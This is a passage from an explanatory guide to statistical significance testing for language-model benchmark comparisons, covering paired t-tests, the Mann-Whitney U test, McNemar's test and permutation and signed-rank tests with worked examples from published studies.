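Even a moderate gain from pairing scores by problem may not change any conclusions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six small models on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, and five of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly whether or not the scores were paired.

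Pairing has a small disadvantage when there are few problems, because the paired test has fewer degrees of freedom. With ten problems, t must exceed 2.26 for a significant result in the paired test but only 2.10 in the unpaired one. If the scores were uncorrelated, the unpaired test would be slightly more likely to detect a real difference. With hundreds of problems, this disadvantage is negligible.

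If two models' scores on the same problems were negatively correlated, the paired standard error would be larger than the unpaired one. This could happen if one model were strong at algebra and weak at geometry and the other were the reverse. The larger standard error would be the right one, because the gap between the models' pass rates would depend heavily on the mix of problems.

### When the scores do not line up

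A paired comparison requires both models' results on the same problems, but published scores often cover different subsets. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on how the research group Epoch AI runs this benchmark, notes that OpenAI scored GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 problems and Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489. Epoch AI uses 484, because the other 16 do not run reliably on its machines. Anthropic scored its later releases on all 500.

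If per-problem results are available, the simplest remedy is to compare the models on the problems that both attempted. This loses little information when the subsets are this large. Leaving out problems also need not change the pass rate much. Epoch AI calculates that leaving out its 16 problems would move GPT-5 Mini's score from 59.9% to 59.8%. The largest possible shift would be 3.2 points, for a model that failed these 16 problems and passed all the others.

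Comparison is harder when two models have been tested on only a few of the same problems. A paired test on the shared problems discards the rest of the data, while an unpaired test on all the data ignores the correlation between the models' scores. *Mistaken identities lead to missed opportunities* (2023) proposes estimating the correlation cautiously from the shared problems and applying it to the whole sample. In its simulations, this method detected real differences more often than existing alternatives while keeping false positives under control.

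If the only published figures are pass rates and their standard errors, nobody can run the paired test. One more number, the correlation between the two models' per-problem scores, is enough to recover the paired standard error. Miller gives the formula:

paired standard error = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × correlation × SE_A × SE_B)

In his invented example for the MATH benchmark, both models have a standard error of 0.7 points and their scores correlate at 0.50. The standard error of the paired difference is √(0.49 + 0.49 − 0.49) = 0.7 points, the same as for each model alone, which is consistent with Wang's rule.

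The correlation must be computed from the same scores as the standard errors. If each score averages ten attempts, a correlation between single attempts would be too low. Rounding the correlation also matters when it is high. In the example table, both models have standard errors of 12.3 points and the correlation is 0.877, so the formula gives a standard error of 6.1 points for the difference. Rounding the correlation to 0.9 would give 5.5 points.

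Without the correlation, a reader can only try plausible values. Suppose two models differ by five points and each has a standard error of 2.2:

| Correlation | Standard error of the difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unpaired) | 3.1 points | 0.11 |
| 0.3 | 2.6 points | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 1.7 points | 0.003 |

Two models' published scores can therefore be the same whether the evidence of a difference between them is weak or strong. So Miller recommends that technical reports list the score difference, its paired standard error and the correlation for each pair of models they compare.

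A leaderboard with one error bar per model cannot show paired standard errors, because each one applies to a specific pair of models. For example, the measured difference between two variants of the same model may be far less noisy than the difference between either variant and a rival. Wang recommends that leaderboard maintainers measure the noise for all pairs of models and release per-problem results, ideally with several attempts at each problem.

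## What does the Mann-Whitney U test ask, and when does it fit?

The paired t-test uses the difference between two models' scores on each problem. Many studies of code-writing models instead use the Mann-Whitney U test, which treats the two models' scores as separate samples and uses only their order. Its null hypothesis is that both samples come from the same distribution. It can detect one kind of difference between the distributions, where a random score from one tends to be higher than a random score from the other.

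### Counting wins

In the example table, each model has ten scores, which are its passes out of ten on the ten problems. The calculation takes three steps:

1. Pool the 20 scores and rank them from lowest to highest. Tied scores share the average of the ranks they occupy. The two scores of 0 occupy ranks 1 and 2, so each gets 1.5. The five scores of 10 occupy ranks 16 to 20, so each gets 18.
2. Add up B's ranks, which gives 116.5.
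3. Subtract 55, the smallest rank sum that ten scores can have (1 + 2 + … + 10). This gives U = 61.5.

We can get the same number by comparing each of B's ten scores with each of A's, which makes 100 pairs. B's score is higher in 56 pairs, lower in 33 and equal in 11. Counting each tie as half a win gives 56 + 5.5 = 61.5.

If the null hypothesis is true, U averages half the number of pairs, here 50. Its variance is:

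variance of U = (n_A × n_B / 12) × [N + 1 − Σ(t³ − t) / (N(N − 1))]

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of scores in the two samples, and N is their total. The sum corrects for ties by running over every group of equal scores, where t is the size of the group. The example table has tied groups of 2, 3, 2, 3 and 5 scores, so the sum is 180 and the variance is 171. The standard deviation is 13.1, which gives z = 11.5 / 13.1 = 0.88 and a p-value of about 0.38. Some software first applies a continuity correction, which moves U half a point towards 50, and reports a p-value of 0.40.

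The U test's p-value is close to the 0.32 from Welch's unpaired t-test on the same scores. The two tests are related, since an ordinary unpaired t-test on the 20 ranks gives t = 0.87 and almost the same p-value as the U test.

Dividing U by the number of pairs gives an effect size that estimates the chance that a random B score beats a random A score, counting ties as half. For the example table it is 0.615. Cliff's delta rescales this to run from −1 to 1. It is the share of pairs that B wins minus the share that B loses, here 0.56 − 0.33 = 0.23, or equivalently 2 × 0.615 − 1. Some papers call it the rank-biserial correlation. A delta of 0 means that neither model tends to score higher, and a delta of 1 means that every B score beats every A score.

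### What the test leaves out

Only ten of the 100 pairs compare A and B on the same problem. B wins seven of these, loses one and ties two. The other 90 pairs compare B's score on one problem with A's score on another, and B wins 49 and loses 32. The U test weights all 100 pairs equally, so comparing B on problem 3 with A on problem 10 counts as much as comparing both models on problem 3.

To see how much information this loses, we can reverse the order of B's scores in the table, so that B passes problem 1 once in ten attempts and problem 10 every time. U is still 61.5 and the Mann-Whitney p-value is still 0.38, because the set of scores has not changed. The paired t-test's p-value rises from 0.016 to about 0.48, because B now does far better than A on some problems and far worse on others.

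The variance formula also assumes that all 20 scores are independent. When the same problems are hard for both models, U varies less than the formula implies. In the example table, the two models' ranks have a correlation of about 0.92, so the real spread of U is less than a third of the assumed one. With scores this strongly correlated, the test would almost never find a significant difference between two equally good models, but it would also miss most real differences.

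### Pass/fail scores

If each model attempts each problem once, every score is 0 or 1. Suppose A passes a of the n problems and B passes b. Among the n² pairs of one score from each model, B's score is higher in b(n − a) and lower in a(n − b), a difference of n(b − a). Dividing by n² gives Cliff's delta, (b − a)/n, which equals the difference between the two pass rates.

Ranking adds no information when there are only two possible scores, so the U test's p-value is also almost the same as that of the two-proportion test, which divides the difference in pass rates by a standard error based on the two models' combined pass rate. The U test's z-score is the two-proportion z-score multiplied by √((N − 1)/N), where N is the total number of scores. For pass rates of 62% and 65% on 500 problems, both tests give a z of 0.985 and a p-value of 0.32.

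Applying the U test to all 200 attempts in the example table therefore repeats the pooling error and gives a p-value of about 0.01 instead of 0.38. A paper that uses the U test should state what counted as one observation.

### When the test and the pass rates disagree

The U test compares each of one model's per-problem pass rates with each of the other's and counts how often each model's is higher, so it can favor the model with the lower average pass rate. Suppose A passes 60% of its attempts on every one of ten problems, while B passes 70% on six of them and 0% on the other four. B has the higher rate in 60 of the 100 pairs, so U favors B, even though B's average pass rate is only 42%, against 60% for A.

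With ten problems, the U test finds no significant difference (p = 0.41). With 100 problems in the same proportions, the U test favors B with a p-value of about 0.008, while Welch's t-test favors A with a p-value below 0.00001. Both calculations are correct. A company that wants as many tasks as possible done should choose A, which completes 60 in every 100, compared with 42 for B.

The U test's comparisons can also go round in a circle. Suppose each of three models has three success rates, each of which applies to a third of the benchmark:

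| Model | Success rates | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| C | 20%, 40%, 90% | 50% |
| D | 10%, 60%, 80% | 50% |
| E | 30%, 50%, 70% | 50% |

C beats D, D beats E, and E beats C, each in five of the nine possible pairings, so a leaderboard cannot rank models by results like these. On 300 problems, all three differences would be significant, with p-values of about 0.02, although the three pass rates are identical.

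The U test can also give significant results too often when two models are equally likely to beat each other but differ in consistency. Suppose one model scores almost exactly 60% in every run, while another's scores vary widely and symmetrically around 60%. Neither tends to score higher, but the test's variance formula assumes that both models' scores have the same distribution. With many runs, and equally many for each model, a U test at the 0.05 level would be significant about 11% of the time. The rate could be higher if the consistent model had more runs than the other.

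The Brunner-Munzel test addresses this problem. Its null hypothesis is only that each model is equally likely to beat the other, and it estimates the variance from the data without assuming equal distributions. For the example table, it gives t = 0.87 and a p-value of about 0.40, close to the U test's result because the two models' scores have similar spreads. Like the U test, it is unpaired, so it ignores which scores come from the same problem. The standard formula fails when every score in one sample beats every score in the other, because the estimated variance is then zero.

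### How the test became common in software engineering

The U test is probably popular in studies of code-writing models largely because of older advice for software engineers. In *A Practical Guide for Using Statistical Tests to Assess Randomized Algorithms*, Arcuri and Briand (2011) checked 107 papers from 2009 and found 16 that used algorithms involving chance, such as programs that search for software failures. Half of these relied on a single run in at least some of their analyses, and only five used any statistical testing. Arcuri and Briand recommended many more runs, the U test in preference to the t-test, and an effect size written Â₁₂, which is U divided by the number of pairs.

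ICSE, the conference that published the guide, later chose it as the most influential paper of its 2011 meeting (*Award Lecture*, 2021). A journal version, *A Hitchhiker's guide to statistical tests for assessing randomized algorithms*, extended the review to papers from 2010. Ortin cites that version as a model for his own recommendations on testing language models, which include using the U test by default for independent samples.

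But Arcuri and Briand were mainly concerned with different data, from two algorithms that each run many times independently, so no run of one corresponds to a particular run of the other. Many of their measures also had no upper limit, such as the number of test cases tried before a program fails. A few extremely long runs can dominate the average of such a measure, and in some cases a true average may not exist.

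Neither concern applies to the success rates of two models on the same problems. The scores are paired by problem, and each lies between 0 and 1. Arcuri and Briand write that a t-test is valid when the measure has fixed limits. For outcomes that are either success or failure, they recommend a test that compares proportions, such as Fisher's exact test. Their guide is therefore weak support for using the U test on per-problem success rates, even though researchers often use it that way.

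### Five prompt formats on the same 164 problems

A recent example shows the harm this choice can do. Thureck, Kühnen and Jacobowitz (2026), in *PromptResponse*, tested whether the format of a programming problem affects how well GPT-4o solves it. They prepared five versions of HumanEval's 164 problems and gave the model ten attempts at each problem in each version, 8,200 attempts in all. Three versions put the original text into a fixed layout (JSON, Markdown or YAML), and a Mistral AI model rewrote the descriptions for another.

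| Version of the problems | Pass rate | Problems passed in all ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| JSON | 90.1% | 79.9% |
| Markdown | 89.0% | 78.7% |
| Original | 88.6% | 75.0% |
| YAML | 87.3% | 73.2% |
| Rewritten by a model | 74.8% | 63.4% |

Thureck and colleagues first compared the success rates with the Kruskal-Wallis test, which extends the U test to more than two groups. It showed a difference somewhere among the five versions (p < 0.001). They then ran U tests on pairs of versions and corrected the p-values for the number of comparisons. The rewritten version did significantly worse than JSON (p = 0.002), while the small gains of JSON and Markdown over the original were not significant.

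They treated the versions as separate groups because each attempt began in a new conversation, which they liken to a study that assigns different people to each condition. A new conversation prevents one attempt from influencing the next, but all five versions contain the same 164 problems, and a problem that is hard in JSON is probably hard in Markdown. The design is closer to a study in which the same 164 people try every condition.

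The main finding holds, because ignoring the matching usually makes a test less sensitive, and the rewritten version still did worse by a wide margin. The results for JSON and Markdown are less informative, because a paired test might have detected a small gain that the U test missed, though only if the scores matched very closely. The published shares of perfect and zero scores imply that the unpaired standard error of the difference between JSON and the original is at least 2.6 points. JSON's lead is 1.5 points, so a paired t-test would find it significant only if the two sets of scores had a correlation above about 0.9.

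Ties also limit what the U test can detect here. Across all five versions, 74% of the per-problem success rates were perfect, and any two perfect rates tie. Two versions can therefore differ in rank mainly through the remaining quarter of the rates.

Ranks are clearly helpful for comparing running times in the same study. Thureck and colleagues also timed the model's code, and one of the 1,640 solutions to the Markdown problems ran for 31 minutes before it ran out of memory. This raised the average for that version from about 0.016 seconds to 1.16 seconds. A rank-based test treats this solution simply as the slowest one, and the Kruskal-Wallis test found no significant difference in running time (p = 0.28). A single problem can't distort a pass rate this way, because on a 164-problem benchmark it can change the rate by at most 0.6 percentage points.

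### Whole runs as observations

The U test fits better when each observation is the pass rate of a complete run. Run 3 of model A has no connection with run 3 of model B, so there is nothing to pair unless the experiment links the runs. Ortin treats two models' results on the same problem as a pair and their whole runs as independent.

He illustrates it by running two models repeatedly on HumanEval at a temperature of 2.0, which he set high to exaggerate the randomness. He ran each model at least 30 times and continued until the 95% interval for its average pass rate was no more than one point wide. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite took 30 runs and averaged 93.4%, while Qwen2.5-Coder 7B took 67 and averaged 82.4%. Every Gemini run scored higher than every Qwen run, so U equals 30 × 67 = 2,010, its largest possible value, and Cliff's delta is 1. The 95% interval for Gemini's lead of 11.0 points runs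 from 10.3 to 11.6.

This interval supports a claim about benchmark accuracy only, as Ortin notes. We can estimate how much wider it would be for generalized accuracy from the figures he reports. The variation between runs gives the prediction noise, and subtracting that from the total variance of a pass/fail score leaves the data noise. If nothing affected whole runs at once, the data noise is about 1.6 points in Gemini's pass rate and 2.2 points in Qwen's. The margin on Gemini's lead would then be about 5 points either way if the two models' success rates were uncorrelated, and about 3 points if their correlation were 0.7, compared with the published 0.6 points. Gemini's lead is larger than both of these wider margins, but a two-point lead with the same published interval would not be.

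The effect size also depends on the unit of analysis. Researchers commonly call a Cliff's delta below 0.147 negligible and one of 0.474 or more large. Ortin's 11-point gap gives a delta of 1, the maximum, when the units are whole runs. When the units are single attempts, delta equals the difference in pass rates, 0.11, which counts as negligible. The run-level delta is larger because averaging over 164 problems removes most of the variation. On a benchmark with thousands of problems, even a one-point gap could give a run-level delta near 1. For pass rates, the difference in percentage points is easier to interpret than either delta.

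### The smallest possible p-value

Few teams can afford 30 runs of an agent benchmark, and many stop at three. With three runs per model, a two-sided U test cannot give a significant result at the 0.05 level, however large the difference. Suppose all three of B's runs score higher than all three of A's, which is the most extreme result possible. If the models were equal, any three of the six runs would be equally likely to be B's, and there are 20 ways to choose them. Two of these are as extreme as the observed result, one with B's runs in the top three places and one with them in the bottom three, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10.

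| Runs per model | Ways to divide the runs | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 184,756 | 0.00001 |

The normal approximation is misleading with only three runs per model. If every run of one model scores higher than every run of the other, the approximation gives z = 1.96 and a p-value of 0.0495 without the continuity correction, which looks significant at the 0.05 level. The exact p-value, found by counting the possible arrangements of the ranks, is 0.10.

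A t-test on the runs does not have this floor because it uses the sizes of the gaps. If A scored 62.0%, 62.2% and 62.4% in its three runs and B scored 65.0%, 65.2% and 65.4%, Welch's t-test would give a p-value below 0.001. The t-test assumes that run pass rates follow a bell curve, which is often reasonable because each rate is an average over many problems, but three runs are too few to check it. With many runs, the choice of test matters little. If the pass rates do follow a bell curve, the U test needs only about 5% more runs than the t-test to detect the same difference.

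### Different sets of problems

The U test also fits when the two samples contain different problems and so can't be paired. In *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks*, Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025) tested whether seven models write Python classes (units of code that group related functions) as well for real projects as for a hand-made benchmark. They used 100 classes from the benchmark, ClassEval, and 400 from real projects. Half of the real classes were old enough that the models had probably seen related code in training, and half came from projects created after the models' training data ended. Each class's score was the share of its automated tests that the model's code passed.

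For each model, Rahman and colleagues compared the three sets of classes with the Kruskal-Wallis test and then with pairwise U tests. All seven models scored 44 to 61 points higher on the hand-made classes, with Cliff's deltas between 0.46 and 0.64. These deltas mean that a random hand-made class had a 73% to 82% chance of scoring higher than a random real one, counting ties as half. Only one model, GPT-OSS, showed a significant difference between the older and newer real classes, and its delta was a negligible −0.125.

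Rahman and colleagues also used U tests to check that the older and newer classes were similar in other respects. The older classes averaged 74 lines of code and the newer ones 188, yet the U test gave a p-value of 0.26. The test compares ranks, and a minority of very long classes can raise an average this much without changing the ranks of most others. If the comparison included all 200 classes in each set, an unpaired t-test on the published averages and standard deviations would give a t of about 5. The p-value of 0.26 is therefore poor evidence that the newer classes weren't longer than the older ones. They treat the similarity of the two sets as an assumption.

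In a later experiment, they gave the models the same real classes with full, partial or no documentation. Each class now had a score under every condition, so they replaced the Kruskal-Wallis and U tests with the Friedman test and the signed-rank test, which compare scores within each class.

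## Which test fits when each model tries each problem once?

Many studies give each model a single attempt at each problem. A problem can then end in only four ways: both models pass, both fail, only A passes, or only B passes. Suppose A passes 60 of 100 problems and B passes 66. Many different grids fit those totals, including these three:

| Only A passes | Only B passes | Both pass | Both fail |
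|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 60 | 34 |
| 2 | 8 | 58 | 32 |
| 20 | 26 | 40 | 14 |

B leads by six problems in every row, but the evidence that B is better is much stronger in the top row than in the bottom one. McNemar's test, the usual test for such data, uses only the discordant problems, the ones that one model passes and the other fails.

### McNemar's test

Let b be the number of problems that only B passes and c the number that only A passes. Problems that both models pass or both fail don't change the difference between their totals, so B's lead is b − c.

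The null hypothesis is that the two models have the same expected pass rate. The outcomes "only A passes" and "only B passes" must then be equally likely, so each discordant problem favors B with probability 1/2, like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability that b + c tosses would split at least as unevenly as the observed counts. With m = b + c and s the smaller of the two counts, the exact formula is:

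p = 2 × [C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, s)] / 2^m

Here C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k problems out of m. If b and c are equal, p is 1. For counts of 2 and 8, the sum is 1 + 10 + 45 = 56, so p = 2 × 56 / 1,024 ≈ 0.11.

Statisticians also know this calculation as the sign test, which drops ties and counts how often each side wins. Wilfrid Dixon and Alexander Mood described the sign test in 1946, and Quinn McNemar published his test for paired proportions a year later. McNemar's version uses the bell curve. If the models are equal, b − c averages zero and has a variance of b + c, so:

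z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Some software reports z² and compares it with the chi-squared distribution, which gives the same p-value.

### One pair of totals, three p-values

| Only A / only B | McNemar, exact | McNemar, z formula | Paired t-test | Unpaired test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 6 | 0.031 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.38 |
| 2 / 8 | 0.11 | 0.058 | 0.057 | 0.38 |
| 20 / 26 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

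The unpaired test uses only the two pass rates, 60% and 66%, so it gives the same p-value in all three cases. That p-value roughly matches the paired ones for counts of 20 and 26, because two models whose successes were unrelated would produce about that many discordant problems. Real models usually agree more often. By Wang's rule of thumb, a paired difference has about the same standard error as one model's pass rate, which implies about 23 discordant problems here. A split of 9 and 15 would give an exact p-value of 0.31, so a typical pair of models with these totals would not differ significantly.

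The exact test needs at least six discordant problems to reach p < 0.05, since five that all favor the same model give 0.0625. It is also cautious. With ten discordant problems, only a split of 9 to 1 or 10 to 0 is significant, and equal models produce one of those about 2% of the time, not 5%. The z formula is too lenient when the counts are small. A continuity correction, which subtracts 1 from the absolute value of b − c before dividing, raises the z formula's p-value for counts of 2 and 8 to 0.11.

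Problems that both models pass or both fail don't affect the p-value, but they affect the size of the gain. Counts of 2 and 8 on a benchmark of 1,000 problems would still give p = 0.11, but B's lead would be 0.6 percentage points instead of 6.

### Why the t-test and the bootstrap nearly agree

When each model tries each problem once, each paired difference is +1, −1 or 0. The variance of the differences is (b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)², apart from the small correction for dividing by n − 1. McNemar's z formula omits the squared term because the mean difference is zero under the null hypothesis. With b = 2 and c = 8 on 100 problems, the variance is 0.0964 with the squared term and 0.1 without it, so the two tests give almost the same result.

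In an appendix, Wang shows that the bootstrap leads to the same variance as the t-test. The bootstrap resamples the problems, whereas the sign test keeps them fixed and tosses a coin to decide which model wins each problem where the two disagree. Wang compares these coin tosses to an imaginary model that gives A's answer half the time and B's answer the other half.

The agreement depends on having enough discordant problems for the bell curve to fit. If B passes 6 problems that A fails, and A passes none that B fails, A can never lead on a redrawn benchmark. The two models tie in about 0.2% of the redrawn benchmarks, which gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.004 if ties count against B. The exact test gives 0.031. The bootstrap p-value is too small here because the method assumes that problems only A can solve do not exist, when the 100 problems may have included none by chance.

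### McNemar's test on 1,006 problems

*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models one attempt at each of 1,006 competitive-programming problems. In the hardest task, a model sees only a problem's description and must write a formal specification, a Rust program, and a proof that the program meets the specification. The Verus verifier then checks the proof. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 68 problems and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 35. The exact McNemar test for this difference gave p = 0.000067.

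Xie and colleagues publish the p-value without the discordant counts, but we can work them out because only 50 and 17 differ by 33 and give that p-value. GPT-5.5 therefore solved 50 problems that Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 17 that GPT-5.5 missed, and both solved 18. An unpaired test on the same totals would give p = 0.0008, about twelve times the published value.

The results were closer when the models received a correct specification and program and had to supply only the proof:

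| Task | Models | Problems passed | Exact McNemar p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | GPT-5.5 / Claude Opus 4.7 | 575 / 274 | below 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| Whole pipeline | GPT-5.5 / Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68 / 35 | 0.000067 |
| Proof only | GPT-5.5 / Gemini 3.1 Pro | 139 / 130 | 0.45 |
| Proof only | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 130 / 136 | 0.66 |

Xie and colleagues caution that the two large p-values do not show that the models are equivalent. For GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a p-value of 0.45 implies about 112 discordant problems, split roughly 60 to 51, which gives a 95% interval for GPT-5.5's lead of about −1.2 to 3.0 points. A three-point lead would be large when both models pass only about 13% of the problems.

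### Equal gains, different p-values

McNemar's test can also compare one model under two conditions. Kjellberg, Fotrousi and Staron (2026), in *Strategies for Guiding LLMs to Use Software Design Patterns*, studied whether asking models to use the Singleton pattern, which allows only one instance of a class, changes how often their code works. Thirteen models attempted 164 Java problems, first with a plain prompt and then under four kinds of guidance, giving one final answer per problem in each condition.

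With one kind of guidance, the model was told only whether its code followed the pattern and could then try again. This raised the pass rate by 6.1 percentage points, or ten problems, for both GPT-OSS (from 75.6%) and Mistral 7B (from 11.0%). The gain was significant for GPT-OSS but not for Mistral. Under the exact test, a ten-problem gain is significant only if the model fails at most five of the problems it passed before. So Mistral must have lost at least six of its original 18 passes and gained at least 16 new ones, while GPT-OSS lost at most five.

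Another entry is harder to explain. Qwen3 8B gained 12.2 points, or 20 problems, when the feedback also listed which parts of the pattern were missing, yet Kjellberg and colleagues do not mark the gain as significant. A gain of that size would be non-significant only if more than 90 of the 164 problems changed result. Two unrelated sets of answers with these pass rates would differ on only about 83, so the missing mark may be an error. Readers could check if the paper published the discordant counts, which are two numbers for each comparison.

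### What a single attempt cannot separate

A discordant problem may reflect a real difference in ability or a lucky pass. In the example table, A's success rate on problem 7 is 20% and B's is 40%. If those were the true rates, one attempt by each model would give a discordant result 44% of the time, and in more than a quarter of those cases A would pass and B would fail. A list of "problems only B can solve" from one run of each model therefore includes some problems that B passed by luck.

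This luck makes real differences harder to detect, but it does not invalidate the p-value, because it favors each model equally often when the two are equal. If the example table's success rates were the true ones and each model tried the ten problems once, on average only B would pass 2.25 problems and only A would pass 0.45. Reaching p < 0.05 would require at least six discordant problems, all in B's favor, which would happen in only about one comparison in 400. The paired t-test on all ten attempts gave p = 0.016.

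In VeriContest, Xie and colleagues gave some of the models ten attempts at the proofs for 200 of the problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 6.5% of them on one attempt and 21.5% in at least one of ten. GPT-5.5 proved 10.5% and 20.5%. A comparison of single attempts would therefore count Gemini as failing most of the problems it could sometimes prove.

Xie and colleagues also say that their confidence intervals, which they computed by resampling problems, leave out the variation from calling a model repeatedly. The intervals do include this variation, because the spread of single pass/fail scores across problems reflects prediction noise as well as data noise. However, single attempts cannot show how much of the noise comes from each source.

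McNemar's test also counts both kinds of noise, so it is usually too cautious about benchmark accuracy. Suppose model A always passes 20 problems that model B always fails, B always passes another 20 that A always fails, and on each remaining problem either both always pass or both always fail. Rerunning the benchmark would never change either pass rate, yet the test treats all 40 discordant problems as chance variation. It gives p = 1, although the models pass different problems.

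### One pair per problem

The coin tosses in McNemar's test must be independent. Test cases within a programming problem therefore can't be counted as separate pairs, because one bug can make a program fail all of them. Suppose A alone passes two problems and B alone passes four, which gives p = 0.69. If each problem has ten test cases and the failing program fails all of them, counting test cases changes the split to 20 against 40 and lowers p to about 0.01 without any new evidence.

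Words in a text raise the same difficulty. Katz, Goldman and colleagues (*MAMELOSHNLM*, 2026) compared a Yiddish language model with Llama 3.1 8B, the general model they built it from. They took 3,112 English sentences whose reference translations contain a word of Hebrew or Aramaic origin and checked whether each model's translation used at least one of those words. The Yiddish model did so in 52.4% of the sentences and Llama in 16.0%. They applied the exact McNemar test to one pass/fail pair per sentence, so repeated words within a sentence did not inflate the count.

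Katz and colleagues also tested whether the models could reduce inflected words to their dictionary forms. On 460 occurrences of forms of the verb "to be", the Yiddish model was right 20.0% of the time and Llama 8.9%, with p < 10⁻⁹. The paper gives the number of words as the sample size, so the test presumably treated each occurrence as a separate observation. But the verb has only a few forms, and a model that has learned one of them will tend to get it right wherever it appears. The 460 occurrences are therefore closer to a few independent observations than to 460, and the p-value is probably far too small. The evidence that the Yiddish model is better at this task in general is more convincing, because it also led by 50.8% to 5.1% on 236 past participles, which come from many different verbs.

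For code, the simplest remedy is to give each problem a single result, such as a pass only if every test case passes. Results on different problems can also depend on one another, for example when several questions are about the same passage, and McNemar's test then overstates the evidence in the same way.

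## Paired t-test, signed-rank test or permutation test?

When each model makes several attempts at a problem, a paired difference has a size as well as a direction. In the example table, B gains five passes on problem 6 and loses one on problem 9. The paired t-test uses these sizes and gives p = 0.016, but that p-value is exact only if the differences are normally distributed. Ten whole numbers between −1 and 5 are too few to check this. The permutation test, the signed-rank test and the bootstrap do not assume a normal distribution.

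### The sign-flip permutation test

The null hypothesis here is that the labels A and B are interchangeable on every problem. B's gain of five passes on problem 6 could then just as easily have been a loss of five. The test has three steps:

1. Add up the paired differences, which gives 18 for the example table.
2. List every way of flipping the signs of the differences. Flipping a zero changes nothing, so only the eight non-zero differences matter, and they have 2⁸ = 256 sign patterns.
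3. Count the patterns whose total is at least as far from zero as 18.

The sizes of the eight differences add up to 20. Their signed sum is 18 or more only if every sign is positive, or if the only negative sign is on one of the three differences of size 1. That makes four patterns, and reversing every sign in these gives four more, so p = 8/256 = 0.031.

No computer can list all the sign patterns for hundreds of non-zero differences, so software flips the signs at random many times. Smucker, Allan and Carterette (2007), in *A Comparison of Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation*, calculate that using 100,000 random patterns gives a typical error of 0.001 for a p-value of 0.05.

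The permutation p-value is about twice the t-test's because the t-test measures the spread around the average gain of 1.8 passes, while the permutation test measures it around zero, the average gain under its null hypothesis. The gain itself therefore adds to the spread in the permutation test. On a benchmark of several hundred problems with a gain of a few points, the two p-values are almost equal.

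If each model attempts each problem once, every non-zero difference is +1 or −1, and the sign-flip test becomes the exact McNemar test. The sign-flip test needs at least six non-zero differences to reach p < 0.05, however large they are.

The permutation test does not assume that the problems are a random sample from a wider population. Smucker and colleagues count this in its favor, because the organizers of search-engine contests choose their test queries by hand. People also choose most benchmark problems by hand. But without this assumption, extending the result to other problems requires a separate argument that the benchmark is representative.

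For a claim about benchmark accuracy, we can shuffle attempts instead of flipping signs. On each problem, we pool the 20 results and randomly assign ten to each model. This keeps each problem's difficulty fixed and tests the null hypothesis that both models have the same success rate on each problem. For the example table, the p-value is below 0.001, consistent with the earlier z-score of 3.8 for these ten problems.

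### The signed-rank test

Frank Wilcoxon published the signed-rank test in 1945, when nobody could compute thousands of sign patterns, to give what he called "a rapid approximate idea" of significance. It replaces the sizes of the differences with ranks, whose chance distribution a printed table can hold. For the example table:

1. Drop the two zero differences.
2. Rank the other eight by size, ignoring their signs. The three differences of size 1 share ranks 1 to 3, so each gets 2. The difference of 2 gets rank 4, the two differences of 3 get 5.5 each, and the differences of 4 and 5 get 7 and 8.
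3. Add up the ranks of the gains, which gives 34, and of the losses, which gives 2.
4. Count the sign patterns in which either sum is 2 or less. There are eight, so p = 8/256 = 0.031.

As Smucker and colleagues point out, the signed-rank test is the sign-flip test applied to ranks. Here the two tests give the same p-value because the same eight sign patterns are the most extreme in both. The sign test discards the ranks too and uses only the direction of each difference. With seven gains and one loss, it gives p = 0.070.

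The signed-rank test's null hypothesis is that the differences are symmetric around zero, so a gain of any size is as likely as a loss of the same size. Many textbooks call it a test of the median difference, which is correct only if the differences are symmetric around their median.

### Zeros and ties

A model's success rate on a real benchmark problem is often exactly 0 or 1. In the LeetCode study by Zhou and colleagues, a model passed or failed all five attempts on about 80% of the problems. Two such models have the same success rate on many problems, so many of the paired differences are zero. The remaining differences take only a few values, so many of them are tied.

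Differences of equal absolute size each get the average of their ranks. Printed tables of p-values assume no ties, so when ties occur the analyst has to count sign patterns or use a normal approximation with a correction for ties. For the example table, the approximation gives a p-value of 0.024, or 0.029 with a continuity correction. The exact p-value is 0.031.

Zero differences are harder to handle. The usual procedure is to drop them, but John Pratt showed in 1959 that this can lower the p-value when the evidence gets weaker. Suppose thirteen paired differences are 0, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 14, 15, 17 and −18. With the zero dropped, the two-sided p-value is 0.034. Now subtract half a point from every difference, which can only weaken the case for B. The zero becomes a small loss with rank 1, every other rank rises by one, and the p-value falls to 0.027.

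Pratt proposed ranking the zeros with the other differences but leaving their ranks out of the sums. This gives a p-value of 0.031 for the example table, the same as dropping the zeros, but the two procedures can differ when there are many of them. A paper that uses the signed-rank test should report how it treated zeros. The permutation test on the average avoids the issue, since flipping the sign of a zero doesn't change it.

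### When the ranks oppose the average

Suppose model B's success rate is 0.1 higher than model A's on eight problems and 0.5 lower on the other two. The average difference is (0.8 − 1.0)/10 = −0.02, so B is slightly worse. In the signed-rank test, the eight gains share ranks 1 to 8, which total 36, and the two losses share ranks 9 and 10, which total 19, so the rank sums favour B.

With ten problems neither lean is significant. The conflict becomes serious on larger benchmarks with the same proportions of gains and losses:

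| Problems | Average difference | Paired t-test | Signed-rank test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −2 points | p = 0.81, favors A | p = 0.46, favors B |
| 100 | −2 points | p = 0.41, favors A | p = 0.009, favors B |
| 1,000 | −2 points | p = 0.009, favors A | p < 0.0001, favors B |

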